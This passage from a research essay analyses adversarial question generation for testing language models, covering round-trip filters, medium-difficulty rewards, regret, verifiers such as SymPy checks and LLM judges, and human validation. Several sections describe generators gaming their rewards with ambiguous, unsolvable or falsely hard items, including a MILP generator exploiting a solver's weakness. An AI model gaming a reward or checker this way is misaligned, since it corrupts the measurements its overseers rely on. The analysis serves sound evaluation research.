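Human raters found errors in about 5% of the items: 3% in mathematics and economics, 6.7% in history and 7.2% in science. If the best model failed every faulty item, those items would account for about 15% of its failures in history and 6% in mathematics. Searching by topic probably reduces this problem, because a few bad questions have little effect on an average over 50 questions.

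However, when the source is hidden, a question may seem precise to a writer who has just read the article but vague to anyone who hasn't. In one published item, the question is "What was the fate of ammonoids during the Permian-Triassic extinction event?" and the reference answer is that they suffered a selective extinction pulse 10 million years before the main event. The article supports that answer, but a well-informed target could fairly reply that nearly all of them died out, because the question doesn't single out the earlier pulse.

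### Round-trip filtering

The third step of the answer-first system above is a round-trip filter. *Synthetic QA Corpora Generation with Roundtrip Consistency* (Alberti, Andor and colleagues, 2019) introduced this method for making training data. A model attempts the question without seeing the intended answer, and the filter keeps the question only if the model's answer matches the intended one. This catches many miskeyed probes, such as GPT-4's question about the first eight primes, where GPT-4's own later answer didn't match the intended one.

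The filter rejects a question whenever the checking model's answer differs from the intended one, even if the question is valid and the checker made a mistake. Suppose a generator writes 700 easy valid probes, 200 hard valid ones and 100 invalid ones. The target fails 5% of the easy probes, 80% of the hard ones and 95% of the invalid ones, which makes 290 failures, about a third of them on invalid probes. The checker gives the intended answer for 95% of the easy probes, 30% of the hard ones and 5% of the invalid ones, and within each group its mistakes are independent of the target's. After filtering, about 86 failures remain, and only 6% of them are on invalid probes. But the filter also removes 114 of the 195 failures on valid probes, nearly all of them on hard questions. Real models tend to fail on the same questions, so the actual loss would be larger.

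If the target is its own checker and always gives the same answer to a given question, the filter keeps exactly the questions that the target gets right, so no genuine errors remain. *Improved Synthetic Training for Reading Comprehension* recommends using a different and preferably stronger model as the checker. That helps, but the test still can't include questions that are too hard for the checker.

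This tradeoff may be acceptable for training data. *Can LLMs Augment Low-Resource Reading Comprehension Datasets?* (2023) filters GPT-4's questions by having the model answer them a second time, and accepts that this raises precision but may lower recall. The tradeoff is worse for an adversarial tester, because such a filter can discard the questions that a strong model gets wrong, which are the ones the tester is looking for.

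A round-trip match doesn't prove that a question is sound either. If the writer and the checker both think of the American state, the question about the capital of Georgia passes with "Atlanta" as its answer. Letting the checker read the writer's source would keep some hard questions from being rejected, because the checker could look up what it doesn't know. But the ammonoid question would also pass, because the checker would get its answer from the same article that supplied the reference answer.

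### A learned reward for difficulty

Thorne, Robinson and colleagues (2024) trained a generator to write harder questions and found that the share of valid questions did not fall (*Increasing the Difficulty of Automatically Generated Questions via Reinforcement Learning*). They wanted cheap reading tests for museums and other heritage institutions, but ran the experiment on SQuAD, a large set of questions people wrote about Wikipedia passages.

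They first had three question-answering models attempt existing SQuAD questions and scored each question by how many of the models got it wrong. They then paired questions about the same passage and trained a reward model to predict which of the two was harder. It chose correctly for 70.7% of held-out pairs when given the passage and 63.7% without it. They also trained Llama-2-7B-chat on SQuAD to write a question and an answer for a given passage. Finally, they trained this generator further by reinforcement learning, using the reward model's score.

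Early runs were often unstable or produced a lot of malformed output, so Thorne and colleagues added format checks that required the output to follow a fixed layout and the answer to be unique in the passage. If an output failed a check, the generator received −|R| instead of the reward model's score, R. A malformed question with a score of 2 therefore received −2, and one with a score of −1 still received −1. As a result, the generator was no longer rewarded for malformed questions that the reward model scored as difficult.

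Each generator wrote one question for each of 2,532 test prompts. A question counted as valid if it passed the format checks and both GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro judged that it had a correct and unambiguous answer. The table shows results for the generator before any training on SQuAD (zero-shot), after supervised training, and after reinforcement learning with the reward model that read the passage. The shares passing the format checks are estimated by dividing the valid share by the share the judges accepted.

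| Generator | Valid, of all outputs | Passing the format checks | Accepted by both judges, of those passing | Accuracy of one target (DeBERTa) on valid questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 14% | about 19% | 73% | 64.4% |
| Supervised | 49% | about 77% | 64% | 65.4% |
| Reinforcement learning | 54% | about 88% | 62% | 60.1% |

The other two targets also did worse after reinforcement learning, with falls of 4.7 and 3.4 points. For DeBERTa, the share of all outputs that were both valid and answered wrongly rose from about 17% to 22%. (This resembles a validated error rate, but with language models instead of people as the judges.)

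The gain in validity seems to come from better formatting. Among questions that passed the format checks, the share that both judges accepted fell from 64% to 62%, and unanswerable questions were still the most common kind of failure. Reinforcement learning with a penalty for malformed output made such output less frequent, but there is no sign that it taught the generator to write questions with determinate answers.

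The judges also affect the accuracy figures. The targets attempted only questions that both judges had accepted, so the rejected questions cannot explain the fall in accuracy. The judges may even have hidden part of the fall by rejecting valid questions that were too hard for them, much as a round-trip filter does. But they also missed some defects. One passage mentioned a museum without naming it, and the judges consistently accepted generated questions such as "What year did the Tate acquire the statue of St John the Baptist?" If the targets fail 95% of the defective questions that the judges accept, a rise of about nine percentage points in the share of such questions would account for the whole fall in DeBERTa's accuracy.

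A human evaluation of 50 passages gives some reassurance. People confirmed both the question and its reference answer for 52% of the outputs after supervised training and the same share after reinforcement learning. Including outputs with a sound question but a wrong reference answer raises the shares to 60% and 64%. These figures agree with the judges' overall rates, but with 50 items the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the evaluation can't rule out a nine-point change.

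The source of the reward probably mattered too. The reward model had learned what makes questions hard from human-written questions, most of which had clear answers. Training never rewarded the generator when a target actually failed one of its questions, so the generator had less opportunity to learn that a missing fact guarantees an error.

In *Language Self-Play For Data-Free Training* (Kuba, Gu and colleagues, 2025), one Llama model both wrote instructions and responded to them. A separate reward model scored the responses during training, and the writer received a higher reward when the scores were low. A penalty for drifting too far from the original model was meant partly to stop the writer from producing meaningless text. Some runs still degenerated into nonsense eventually, although the pattern Kuba and colleagues describe is that the responder answered most requests in Python.

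To fix this, they added a quality score from the original model, with points for a clearly identifiable task and a clear, specific instruction. They found that training could then continue more or less indefinitely. But the trained models performed almost the same with and without the score, winning 40.6% and 40.1% of comparisons against the starting model. Because quality is added to difficulty, a vague but very hard instruction can also outscore a clear one of moderate difficulty. One instruction they print, from after 1,000 iterations, requires a working submarine that can dive to 100 metres using only a 12-litre scuba tank.

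### Rewarding medium difficulty

Many recent systems pay the generator most when the target succeeds about half the time. If p is the target's success rate on a question, a common reward is

r(p) = 1 − 2|p − 0.5|.

This is 1 when p is 0.5, 0.5 when p is 0.25 or 0.75, and 0 when the target always succeeds or always fails. The reason is that these systems train the target by comparing several attempts at the same question, and the target learns nothing from the comparison if all of them are right or all are wrong. *D2Evo* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) connects the strength of the training signal to the variance of the outcome, p(1 − p), which is largest at p = 0.5.

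The reward is zero for a question that the target always fails, such as the one about prednisone with an arbitrary dose as its reference answer. But like the bug writer's reward, it can be high for an ambiguous question. If the target answers the Georgia question with "Atlanta" half the time and "Tbilisi" the other half, p is 0.5 whichever city is the reference answer, and the question gets the maximum reward of 1. Any reward that depends only on p will be the same for this question as for a valid one that the target answers correctly half the time.

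R-Zero (2025), a system for improving a model without outside data, uses a version of the formula that doesn't need a reference answer. A questioner and a solver start from the same model and train in turn. The solver attempts each question several times, and its most common answer becomes the label. According to *Self-Evolving Visual Agent via Margin Reward* (2026), R-Zero replaces p with s, the share of attempts that agree with the label. The questioner's reward is therefore highest when the solver's answers disagree. If the solver makes the same mistake every time, s is 1 and the questioner gets no reward, even though a tester would want to find such a question.

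*Questioning the Questions* (Li, Huang et al., 2026) examined R-Zero's questions over five rounds. GPT-5.6 Sol judged whether each question in a random sample of 200 per round was well posed, and the share that passed fell from 76.5% to 39.5%. R-Zero then trains the solver only on questions for which s is between 0.3 and 0.8, and this filter lowered the share further. By the fifth round, only 27.6% of the retained questions were well posed, and the odds that a question was ill-posed were about 1.7 times as high after the filter as before it.

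This is much more direct evidence of learned drift than the benchmark audits, since the samples came from everything the questioner wrote, not just recorded failures. However, one model made all the judgements, and the questioner was rewarded for disagreement rather than errors. The first sample also came from round one, so it doesn't show what an untrained questioner would have written. Still, the 37-point fall is far larger than the sampling error for groups of 200.

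The figures also limit how accurate R-Zero's labels could have been. A majority vote can't be correct on a question that has no correct answer, so at most 76.5% of the labels in the full pool could be right in round one and at most 39.5% in round five. Among the questions used for training in round five, the limit was 27.6%. Zhang and colleagues measured how often the majority label matched GPT-5.2's answer, and found that R-Zero's rate was lower than their own system's and soon levelled off instead of falling. This need not conflict with the drop in the limit between rounds one and five, because their comparison covered fewer rounds and two models can agree on an answer to an ill-posed question if they make the same assumption.

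Bad questions also harmed the solver. Li, Huang and colleagues trained it on 1,273 questions, 507 of them ill-posed, and repeated the training with repaired versions of those 507. Its average score on seven mathematics tests was 46.5 with the original questions and 49.9 with the repaired ones. Variety also suffered, with three types of problem making up 59.5% of a sample from the fifth round. R-Zero penalises questions with similar wording, but it had split the most common type into 22 clusters, so the penalty was weak.

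### Gates, penalties and anchor problems

A gate sets the difficulty reward to zero or below for any question that fails a validity check, so a generator can't make up for a defect with difficulty, as it could with an added quality score. In *Skill Self-Play*, Huang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) use the reward 1 − 2|p − 0.5| and warn that, alone, it can lead the generator to fake difficulty with ill-posed or unsolvable tasks. Their system draws on a library of "skills", which are packages of instructions, examples and small programs that check a particular type of task. A task earns the difficulty reward only if it has the right structure, passes the skill's checks, and gets a single majority answer from the solver that matches the reference answer. Tasks that come from open-ended exploration without a skill skip the skill's checks.

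The last condition is a round-trip filter with the target as its checker, so it has the weakness described above. If the solver usually gives the same wrong answer to a valid question, the gate rejects the question. The gate also catches only some ambiguous questions. If the solver's eight attempts at the Georgia question split four to four, there is no majority answer and the question fails. If the solver answers "Atlanta" five times and "Tbilisi" three times, and the reference answer is "Atlanta", the question passes and earns 0.75.

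The approach improved the trained solvers by up to 42.9 points on tests of using software tools and up to 12.0 on logic puzzles. In the logic experiments, generation without skills produced no valid puzzles. These results suggest that programs that check specific types of task are useful, but solver scores don't measure what share of the accepted tasks were valid.

*WIST* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines hidden sources with a penalty. The same model serves as the writer, which creates questions from a web page, and the solver, which answers them without the page. A rule-based check flags questions that are malformed or whose answers a program couldn't verify, and the writer receives a fixed penalty of 0.1 for each one. The other questions earn a positive reward that peaks when the solver succeeds half the time. This kind of check can confirm that a program can compare "Atlanta" with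 another answer, but not whether "Georgia" in the question refers to the US state or the country.

WIST raised a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model's average score over a range of tests from 33.3 to 43.1, compared with 40.6 for R-Zero. On a smaller model it did slightly worse than SPICE, which draws on a curated collection of documents. Li, Li and colleagues think noisy web pages may be the reason. They acknowledge that reliable checking is difficult in subjects such as law and medicine, where a question may have several acceptable answers.

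D2Evo uses anchor problems, real problems with known answers that the current solver gets right between 40% and 80% of the time. The questioner sees an anchor with its worked solution and writes a new problem of similar difficulty. This is close to altering a solved problem, but the questioner can change anything, so the anchor's answer doesn't determine the new one. The label again comes from a majority vote of the solver, and GPT-5.2 checks it before the solver trains on it.

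Zhang and colleagues tested the questioner by generating four problems from each of 500 anchors and comparing the majority labels with GPT-5.2's answers. With the smaller Qwen3 model, agreement was 33.7% before training and 64.5%, 70.8% and 76.5% after successive rounds. Difficulty, measured by the untrained model's error rate, rose from 58.1% after the first round to 73.9% after the third. So the questions became harder while their labels became more reliable, at least by this measure. The same later solver labelled the questions from every round, so the improvement comes from the questions and not from a better labeller. After the third round, about a quarter of the labels still disagreed with GPT-5.2, but some of those labels may be correct.

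*Questioning the Questions* proposes its own gate in a system called R-Quest. Its developers first train the solver to reply "INVALID" to flawed questions, with a penalty for rejecting sound ones. If more than half of nine replies are "INVALID", the questioner receives a negative reward. Otherwise, it can earn a reward for disagreement if the question isn't too similar to others in the batch. After ten rounds, the solver's average score in mathematics was 5.75 points above the starting model's, while R-Zero's was 11.57 points below it. The questioner can still earn the full reward for an ambiguous question if only four of the nine replies are "INVALID", so the method depends on how well the solver recognises ambiguity.

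### Regret

Regret compares the target with another solver. If p_ref is the reference solver's success rate on a question and p is the target's, then

regret = p_ref − p.

*Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) introduced PAIRED, a method in which an adversary generates training environments such as mazes. An adversary that only tries to minimise an agent's success can make the maze unsolvable by walling off the exit. PAIRED instead rewards the adversary for how much better a second agent does than the first, and this gap is zero for a maze that neither can solve. The adversary therefore has to build mazes that the second agent can solve better than the first. As the first agent improves, easy mazes no longer produce a gap, so the adversary has to find more complex ones. In the experiments, agents trained this way did better in unfamiliar environments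 than agents trained against an adversary that only minimised success.

The table applies three rewards to test questions. The success rates are invented.

| Question | Reference solver succeeds | Target succeeds | Reward for failure (1 − p) | Medium-difficulty reward | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, hard for the target | 90% | 20% | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Valid, too hard for both | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
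| Prednisone question with an arbitrary dose as its answer | 0% | 0% | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Georgia question, both solvers divided evenly | 50% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Georgia question with "Tbilisi" as its answer, reference solver always says "Tbilisi" | 100% | 50% | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Of the three, only regret gives its highest reward to the hard valid question. It gives no reward for the prednisone question or for the Georgia question when both solvers are divided in the same way. But the last row shows it can reward an ambiguous question if the reference solver happens to share the writer's reading.

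Regret works only if the reference solver is better than the target at the kind of question the tester cares about. Otherwise regret is zero on the most useful questions, just as on impossible ones. The reference solver must also make different mistakes from the writer. If the writer lists x³ as an antiderivative of 2x and the reference solver makes the same error, the miskeyed question has high regret against a target that correctly answers x².

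The reference solver also mustn't learn the writer's intentions in some other way. This is a bigger problem for questions than for mazes, because the generator writes the answer that counts as correct, whereas a maze's walls determine whether an agent has reached the exit, whatever the adversary intended. If developers train the generator and the reference solver together, as partners against the target, they could settle on a convention, such as "Georgia" always meaning the country. The reference solver would then succeed on questions that nobody else could interpret. It is safer to use a separately trained solver or people who have no contact with the writer, which is the idea behind comparing human and model accuracy.

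Finally, both solvers need enough attempts to measure the gap between them reliably. If each tries the evenly divided Georgia question eight times, the true regret is zero, but the measured gap has a standard deviation of 25 percentage points. A generator that produces many such questions and selects those with the largest measured gaps will therefore still keep ambiguous ones. Running both solvers again on the selected questions would identify most of these, because a gap that arose by chance will usually shrink the second time.

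## Verifier models that check a question before a failure counts

Most of the gates described so far depend on formatting rules, majority votes or the target's own ability to spot a flawed question. The alternative is a separate verifier, a program or model that accepts or rejects a probe before the target's failure on it counts. Its false-accept rate is the share of invalid probes it accepts, and its true-accept rate is the share of valid probes it accepts.

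Lai and colleagues built their system, VHG (verifier-backed hard problem generation), around such a check. The setter takes an existing problem as a seed and writes a new problem, x, with a reference solution, y\*. If the verifier accepts the pair, the solver attempts the problem several times, and the setter's reward is

R(x, y\*) = 1 − Acc(x, y\*),

where Acc is the share of attempts that are correct. If the verifier rejects the pair, the reward is 0, however badly the solver would have done.

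This reward keeps rising as the solver's accuracy falls to zero, unlike the medium-difficulty rewards. The setter therefore gets the highest reward for a valid problem that the solver never gets right, which is also what an adversarial tester wants. With a perfect verifier, the setter's average reward is the validated error rate, (1 − u) f_a.

### An exact check for integrals

Solving an indefinite integral means finding an antiderivative, a function whose derivative is the given expression. The setter writes the expression, f, and the antiderivative, F. SymPy, a program for symbolic mathematics, checks that both are well formed, differentiates F and compares the result with f. It would reject the earlier miskeyed probe, which gave x³ as an antiderivative of 2x, because the derivative of x³ is 3x². The task and its form are also the same in every probe, so there is little room for ambiguity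 or a missing premise.

The setter can write integrals that it could not solve, because differentiating is much easier than integrating. From the seed −1/x, one setter produced the problem

∫ (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x² dx.

The answer is −sin(ln|x|)/x, which is the seed multiplied by sin(ln|x|). Checking it takes one use of the product rule, but a solver has to work backwards from the result.

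The check can still make mistakes. In an earlier version of the paper, a later test rejected 2 of the 4,076 pairs the verifier had accepted. Symbolic software can also fail to recognise that two complicated expressions are equal, and would then reject a valid pair.

The table shows how the setter changed during training. A problem is "hard" if the solver gets it right in at most 30% of its attempts. The last row is the share of valid pairs multiplied by the solver's failure rate on them.

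| | Step 0 | Step 50 | Step 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid pairs, of all outputs | 30.6% | 65.2% | 75.5% |
| Solver's success rate on valid problems | 36.2% | 42.0% | 17.6% |
| Both valid and hard, of all outputs | not given | 27.5% | 58.5% |
| Average reward (calculated) | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.62 |

The setter first learned to write valid pairs and only later made them harder. The reward formula may explain the order. At step 0, one more percentage point of valid pairs adds about 0.64 points to the average reward, while one more point of solver failure on valid pairs adds only 0.31. By step 50 the two gains are 0.58 and 0.65, so it pays slightly more to make valid problems harder. (How easily training can change each of them also matters.)

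Validity and difficulty therefore rose together over the whole run, whereas R-Zero's share of well-posed questions fell from round to round. But Lai and colleagues did not train a setter without the verifier, so the size of the verifier's effect is unknown. I expect it to be large, since 69% of the setter's outputs were invalid at the start.

A mistake in the differentiation often produces an expression with no antiderivative in elementary functions, such as e^(−x²). A setter rewarded only for the solver's errors would have received the full reward for that question.

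The 75.5% also appears to include repeated integrals. It appears to correspond to 249 valid outputs out of 330, ten for each of 33 seed functions, and those 249 contained only 102 distinct integrals. The verifier accepted 22% of the 18,663 distinct candidates in the earlier version's pool. A tester who wants distinct problems should therefore expect a much lower share to be valid than the training curve suggests.

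An exact verifier doesn't control where the difficulty comes from either. Lai and colleagues give one integral that the untrained solver failed on every sampled attempt. It has three long terms, two of which simplify to e^(∛x) log x after some cancellation. The setter seems to have multiplied its seed by log x and left the derivative unsimplified. The problem is valid, but part of its difficulty may come from simplification that a human writer would have done first.

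### Why agreement is a poor substitute

R-Zero uses agreement among the solver's attempts both to label questions and to choose which to keep. If the solver always gets a valid problem wrong, R-Zero therefore either discards the problem or keeps it with a wrong label.

VHG can keep valid problems that the solver never gets right, because the setter supplies the correct answer and SymPy supplies the proof. VHG ran for three iterations, each of which trained the setter further and then the solver. Valid integrals that the solver failed on every attempt made up 4.6%, 7.0% and 8.7% of the candidate pools in those iterations. A filter based on agreement would have lost or mislabelled all of them.

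Keeping every unsolved problem without checking it would be worse. In the earlier version of the paper, 46.0% of VHG's candidates were problems that the solver got right less than 10% of the time. If that pool resembles the first of the three, only about one in ten of the unsolved candidates was valid.

VHG also produced better solvers than R-Zero. The table shows the VHG solver's advantage in single-attempt accuracy after one iteration, in percentage points.

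| Compared with | Integrals | General mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| The untrained model | +20.0 | +12.2 |
| Reinforcement learning on existing problems only | +4.3 | +1.4 |
| The same, plus the examples used to prepare the setter | +5.9 | +1.5 |
| R-Zero's best iteration | +10.9 | +2.8 |

Most of the improvement over the untrained model comes from ordinary training on existing problems. The second and third rows come closest to an ablation, but they leave out the generated problems altogether, so they can't separate the verifier's contribution from the setter's. The comparison with R-Zero has the same limitation because VHG, unlike R-Zero, starts from existing problems and prepares its setter on worked examples from a DeepSeek model. Lai and colleagues therefore describe it as a comparison of complete systems.

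### A language model as the verifier

Most questions have no check equivalent to differentiation. For general mathematics, VHG first applies fixed rules that reject malformed outputs, missing or multiple final answers, and near-copies of the seed. It then gives a language model, DeepSeek V3.2, the seed, the new problem and the setter's solution. The model checks whether the problem is unambiguous and gives enough information, whether the solution is correct, whether the final answer covers everything asked, and whether the problem is related to the seed without copying it.

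Checking a proposed solution is usually easier than finding one, so this verifier can accept some problems that it couldn't solve. But it may also miss an error because the solution is fluent. Lai and colleagues acknowledge that the verifier can accept subtle mistakes and underspecified problems, and they claim exact validity only for integrals.

One of their published examples shows how little a pass can mean. The seed concerns a triangle ABC in which

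tan((B − C)/2) tan(A/2) = 1/29 and tan((C − A)/2) tan(B/2) = 1/27,

and asks for tan((A − B)/2) tan(C/2). The setter's version adds that the sides opposite A and B are in the ratio 13 to 15. The two original conditions already imply that ratio, and the answer is −1/14 with or without it. The new sentence even makes the problem easier, because the answer is simply (13 − 15)/(13 + 15). The problem is sound, and the verifier's instructions don't require a variant to be harder than its seed. But the setter has added nothing to what the seed already tests.

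The difference between the two verifiers matters most for problems that strong solvers fail. The earlier version of the paper tested larger models on problems chosen because they were hard for the small solver. In eight attempts, the largest model, Qwen3-32B, failed to solve about 14% of the integrals and about 29% of the general problems. The exact check shows that the failures on integrals are genuine. Some of the general problems may be defective, because selecting problems that a solver fails also raises the share of defective problems that the verifier missed.

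### What an imperfect verifier leaves behind

Suppose that 30% of a generator's probes are invalid, and that the target fails 95% of those and 10% of the valid ones. Out of 1,000 probes, it fails 285 invalid ones and 70 valid ones, so 80% of its failures are on invalid probes. Now add a verifier that accepts 10% of invalid probes and 90% of valid ones, and assume that its mistakes are unrelated to the target's. On average, it accepts 28.5 of the invalid probes that the target failed and 63 of the valid ones, so the invalid share of the remaining failures falls to 31%.

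That is a large improvement, but nearly a third of the failures are still on bad questions. The verifier adds a third factor to the earlier odds formula. If a_u is the false-accept rate and a_a is the true-accept rate, the odds that an accepted failure is invalid are

[u / (1 − u)] × (f_u / f_a) × (a_u / a_a).

In this example, the verifier divides the odds by nine for every target. So as the target improves and f_a falls, a larger share of the failures that the same verifier accepts are invalid. The last column of the table shows the false-accept rate at which only 5% of accepted failures would be invalid.

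| Target's failure rate on valid probes (f_a) | Invalid share of failures, no verifier | Invalid share, with verifier | False-accept rate needed for a 5% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 50% | 10% | 4.7% |
| 10% | 80% | 31% | 1.2% |
| 5% | 89% | 48% | 0.6% |
| 1% | 98% | 82% | 0.1% |

The verifier may not remove the incentive to write invalid questions. Under VHG, the average reward is a_u f_u for an invalid probe and a_a f_a for a valid one. With the rates above and f_a at 10%, these are 0.095 and 0.090, so the reward is still slightly higher for an invalid probe. The incentive disappears only if a_u / a_a is smaller than f_a / f_u. If the target fails 40% of valid probes, a verifier with a false-accept rate of 10% easily meets this condition. If the target fails 5%, the false-accept rate would have to be below about 4.7%.

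The analysis so far treats the two rates as fixed, but the false-accept rate is an average over different defects, and training can change the mixture. Suppose the verifier always catches missing information, which accounts for 90% of the invalid probes, and never catches a certain kind of ambiguity, which accounts for the other 10%. The average false-accept rate is still 10%, but a probe with that kind of ambiguity earns a reward of 0.95, more than ten times as much as a valid one, so training would push the setter towards writing such probes. If all the invalid probes came to have this defect, with their total number unchanged, 82% of the accepted failures would be invalid. That is slightly worse than having no verifier, because the verifier would accept every invalid probe while still rejecting a tenth of the valid ones.

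The true-accept rate can similarly mislead if the verifier, like a round-trip filter, rejects valid probes because it makes the same mistakes as the target. Suppose it accepts 97% of the valid probes that the target gets right but only 27% of those that the target gets wrong. Its true-accept rate is still 90%, since the target gets most valid probes right. But the verifier accepts only 19 of the 70 genuine errors, and 60% of the accepted failures are on invalid probes.

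Researchers could measure both effects using integrals. They could ask a language model to verify pairs whose status SymPy has already determined, then calculate the model's two rates separately for problems that the target solves and problems that it fails. Repeating this at successive stages of the setter's training, with the language model supplying the reward, would show whether the false-accept rate rises as the setter adapts.

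### Checking that a rewrite keeps its old answer

Verification is easier when the correct answer is already known. In *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning*, Hou, Xiao and colleagues (2026) present MASTER, a system in which a language model rewrites solved problems to make a target model answer incorrectly. A verifier compares each rewrite with the original problem and the target's answer with the known one. A failure counts only if the meaning is unchanged and the answer is wrong. Otherwise, the rewriter receives the verdict and tries again, with up to three rewrites in each of five parallel attempts.

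In one problem, Marie pays $50 for a chicken meal, milk, apples and some boxes of pizza at $8.50 each, and the solver has to find the number of boxes, which is 2. A rewrite added two bottles of water and a $2 discount, which would leave $18 for pizza, or about 2.1 boxes. The target answered 1, and the verifier rejected the rewrite because it changed the problem's meaning. Without that check, a question with no sensible answer would have counted as a failure by the target. In the next rewrite, Marie picks up some water but returns it before paying, so the answer is still 2.

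Human annotators checked samples of the failures that the verifier had accepted. They judged 98% to be genuine when the verifier was Qwen2.5-32B and 91% when it was GPT-4o-mini. In a further sample of 120 failures accepted by Qwen2.5-32B, 117 were genuine. These figures measure precision, the share of accepted failures that are genuine. Hou and colleagues prioritized precision over recall, reasoning that any failures the verifier misses would only make the target look more robust than it is. That reasoning holds for the overall score, but the verifier could still be rejecting the hardest rewrites.

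Precision also depends on the target model. MASTER mainly targeted small models, and it found a failing rewrite for 46% to 94% of the problems they had originally solved. There were 3 bad failures for every 117 good ones, a ratio of 1 to 39. If a stronger target failed valid rewrites a tenth as often and nothing else changed, the ratio would be 10 to 39, and about a fifth of the accepted failures would be bad.

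Repeated attempts make this worse, because MASTER needs only one accepted failure per problem. At the earlier rates, 30% of rewrites are invalid, the target fails 95% of those, and the verifier accepts 10% of them. Even a target that never fails a valid rewrite then has a 2.85% chance of producing a false failure on each attempt. Over 15 independent attempts, the chance of at least one is 35%, so this target would appear to fail on about a third of the problems.

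A model that fails a fair rewritten question once may not fail it consistently. Hou and colleagues ran two of the targets five more times on the rewrites they had answered incorrectly, with some randomness in the replies, and the targets were right 41% to 54% of the time. The verifier had confirmed that the question was fair and that one reply was wrong, but measuring how often the target would fail required more runs.

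### A panel that judges only the reply

*AdversaBench* (Khandelwal, 2026) uses three language models to judge whether the target's reply violates a written description of the expected behaviour, and a fourth to settle disagreements. This can reduce grading errors, but the judges are not asked whether the question is well posed or whether the description is correct. If the description is wrong, they can all reach the same wrong verdict.

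The distinction matters because one of the system's five ways of altering a prompt is to add conflicting requirements. In one published example, the prompt is "Summarize this in exactly 3 sentences but also provide a detailed explanation", with no text to summarise. The expected behaviour is exactly three sentences, including the explanation. The target wrote several paragraphs. Two judges marked this as a failure, one passed it, and the fourth model confirmed the failure. Three very long sentences might meet both requirements, but a target that prioritised the detailed explanation has not clearly made a mistake.

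Khandelwal reports confirmed failures for all 45 starting prompts against a deliberately weak target. The panel checks that a failure belongs in the right-hand column of the earlier table, but not whether it belongs in cell B or cell D. No independent raters checked the descriptions of expected behaviour, so the share of valid probes is unknown.

Disagreement between the judges may still be informative. They split on a third of the instruction-following prompts but on none of the reasoning prompts. (Some of the other percentages seem to come from the pilot study's 30 prompts, although their tables are labelled as covering 45.) A split can mean that a judge made a mistake or that the prompt has more than one reasonable reading. A developer could send the prompts that judges disagree on for a separate validity check before counting any failure on them.

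### A solver that proves a problem feasible

Optimisation problems also allow an exact check, and they cover a wider range of tasks than integrals. Singla, Pareek and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching LLMs to Generate Challenging MILP Instances via Solver Feedback*, train language models to write mixed-integer linear programs. The goal in these problems is to find the best plan that satisfies a set of linear constraints, where some quantities must be whole numbers. A company might need to decide which warehouses to open and how much to ship from each at the lowest total cost. The language model writes only the problem, and SCIP, a conventional piece of optimisation software, looks for the best plan.

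The reward is zero unless the problem is readable, belongs to the requested type, and has a feasible solution and a finite optimum. A problem with contradictory constraints therefore gets no reward, and the generator supplies no reference answer that could be wrong. Difficulty is measured by how much work the solver SCIP has to do, mainly how many branches it searches, rather than by a target model's errors. The check establishes that the mathematical problem has an answer, but it would not show whether a description in words matched that problem.

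On warehouse problems, training the larger of two models raised the share of feasible outputs by 9 to 19 percentage points, depending on problem size, and multiplied the median number of branches by 1.7 to 5.0. On max-cut, a graph problem, difficulty also rose, but at the largest size the feasible share fell from 97% to 77%, mostly because the model didn't finish writing the problem. The gate withholds reward from invalid outputs but doesn't guarantee that training makes them rarer.

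Singla and colleagues had trained an earlier generator using rewards from another solver, HiGHS, and measured difficulty before HiGHS had tightened the constraints. The generator learned to exploit this by writing constraints with needlessly large limits. For example, if a constraint lets an open warehouse ship up to 1,000 units, a solver that temporarily allows fractions can ship 10 units by opening 1% of the warehouse at 1% of the cost. Its first estimate of the total cost is then far too low, which makes the problem look hard. SCIP and a commercial solver, Gurobi, tightened the constraints and solved between a third and more than half of these problems without any search, while HiGHS did so for at most 6%.

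Those problems were feasible, so this is evidence about false difficulty, not false validity. It is still a measured case of a generator adapting to its checker's weaknesses. Singla and colleagues responded by measuring difficulty after the solver had tightened the problem, and by testing the new generators with two solvers that were not used to train them. The larger model's problems remained harder than those of its untrained version under both solvers, except for the smallest warehouse problems under Gurobi, where the typical problem from either model needed no search.

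Developers of question generators could take the same precaution by keeping one verifier out of training. If the training verifier accepts more of the generator's probes over time while the held-out verifier accepts fewer, the generator is probably exploiting the training verifier. VHG already has the two verifiers needed for this test in general mathematics, since DeepSeek V3.2 supplies the setter's reward and GPT-5.4 later checks the problems chosen for training the solver. But two language models can miss the same ambiguity, so steady agreement between them would not rule out exploitation.

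## Human judgement of whether a question can be answered

To measure how often a verifier accepts bad questions, researchers need another way to identify them. Integrals can be checked exactly, but for most questions the standard is human judgement. People also make mistakes, and the kind of mistake depends on whether they are labelling a question as answerable or not, checking its reference answer, or trying to answer it without seeing the reference answer.

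Labelling is quick, but a judge who thinks only of the American state will label the question about the capital of Georgia as answerable. The label also doesn't show whether the reference answer is right. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) gives an idea of how many defects this can miss. It reports a manual check of 180 generated questions about passages, 30 from each of six versions of a question generator. The percentages correspond to 37 defective items, and 32 of those were questions whose answer differed from the one the generator had started from. A judge who only labelled the questions would probably have accepted most of the 32. (Not all of them were sound questions, though. One asked who replaced John Simm as the Tenth Doctor, but the passage says that Simm played a different character, the Master.)

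Checking the reference answer catches many questions whose reference answer is wrong. However, a judge who has seen the answer may read the question in whatever way makes that answer correct. If the judge also has the source, even the vague question about ammonoids from earlier would pass. The human evaluation of Thorne and colleagues' generator recorded sound questions with wrong answers separately, so faulty answers were not confused with faulty questions.

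When judges answer the question themselves, a match with the reference answer shows that someone else could reach it from the question alone. But the judges may share an assumption with the writer, as many people did when they answered "orange" to the question about the sky in *The Ninth Wave*. A mismatch is harder to interpret, because the question may be defective or the judge may not know the answer.

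When a person can't answer a specialist question, the reason is often more likely to be their lack of knowledge than a flaw in the question. Most adults could not integrate (sin(ln|x|) − cos(ln|x|)) / x², but differentiating the reference answer proves that the problem has a solution. If a panel of mathematicians also failed, that would only show that the problem is hard. A failed attempt is evidence against a question when the judge can name the missing information, point out a contradiction or false premise, or give a second answer that fits equally well.

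### Separating defects from difficulty

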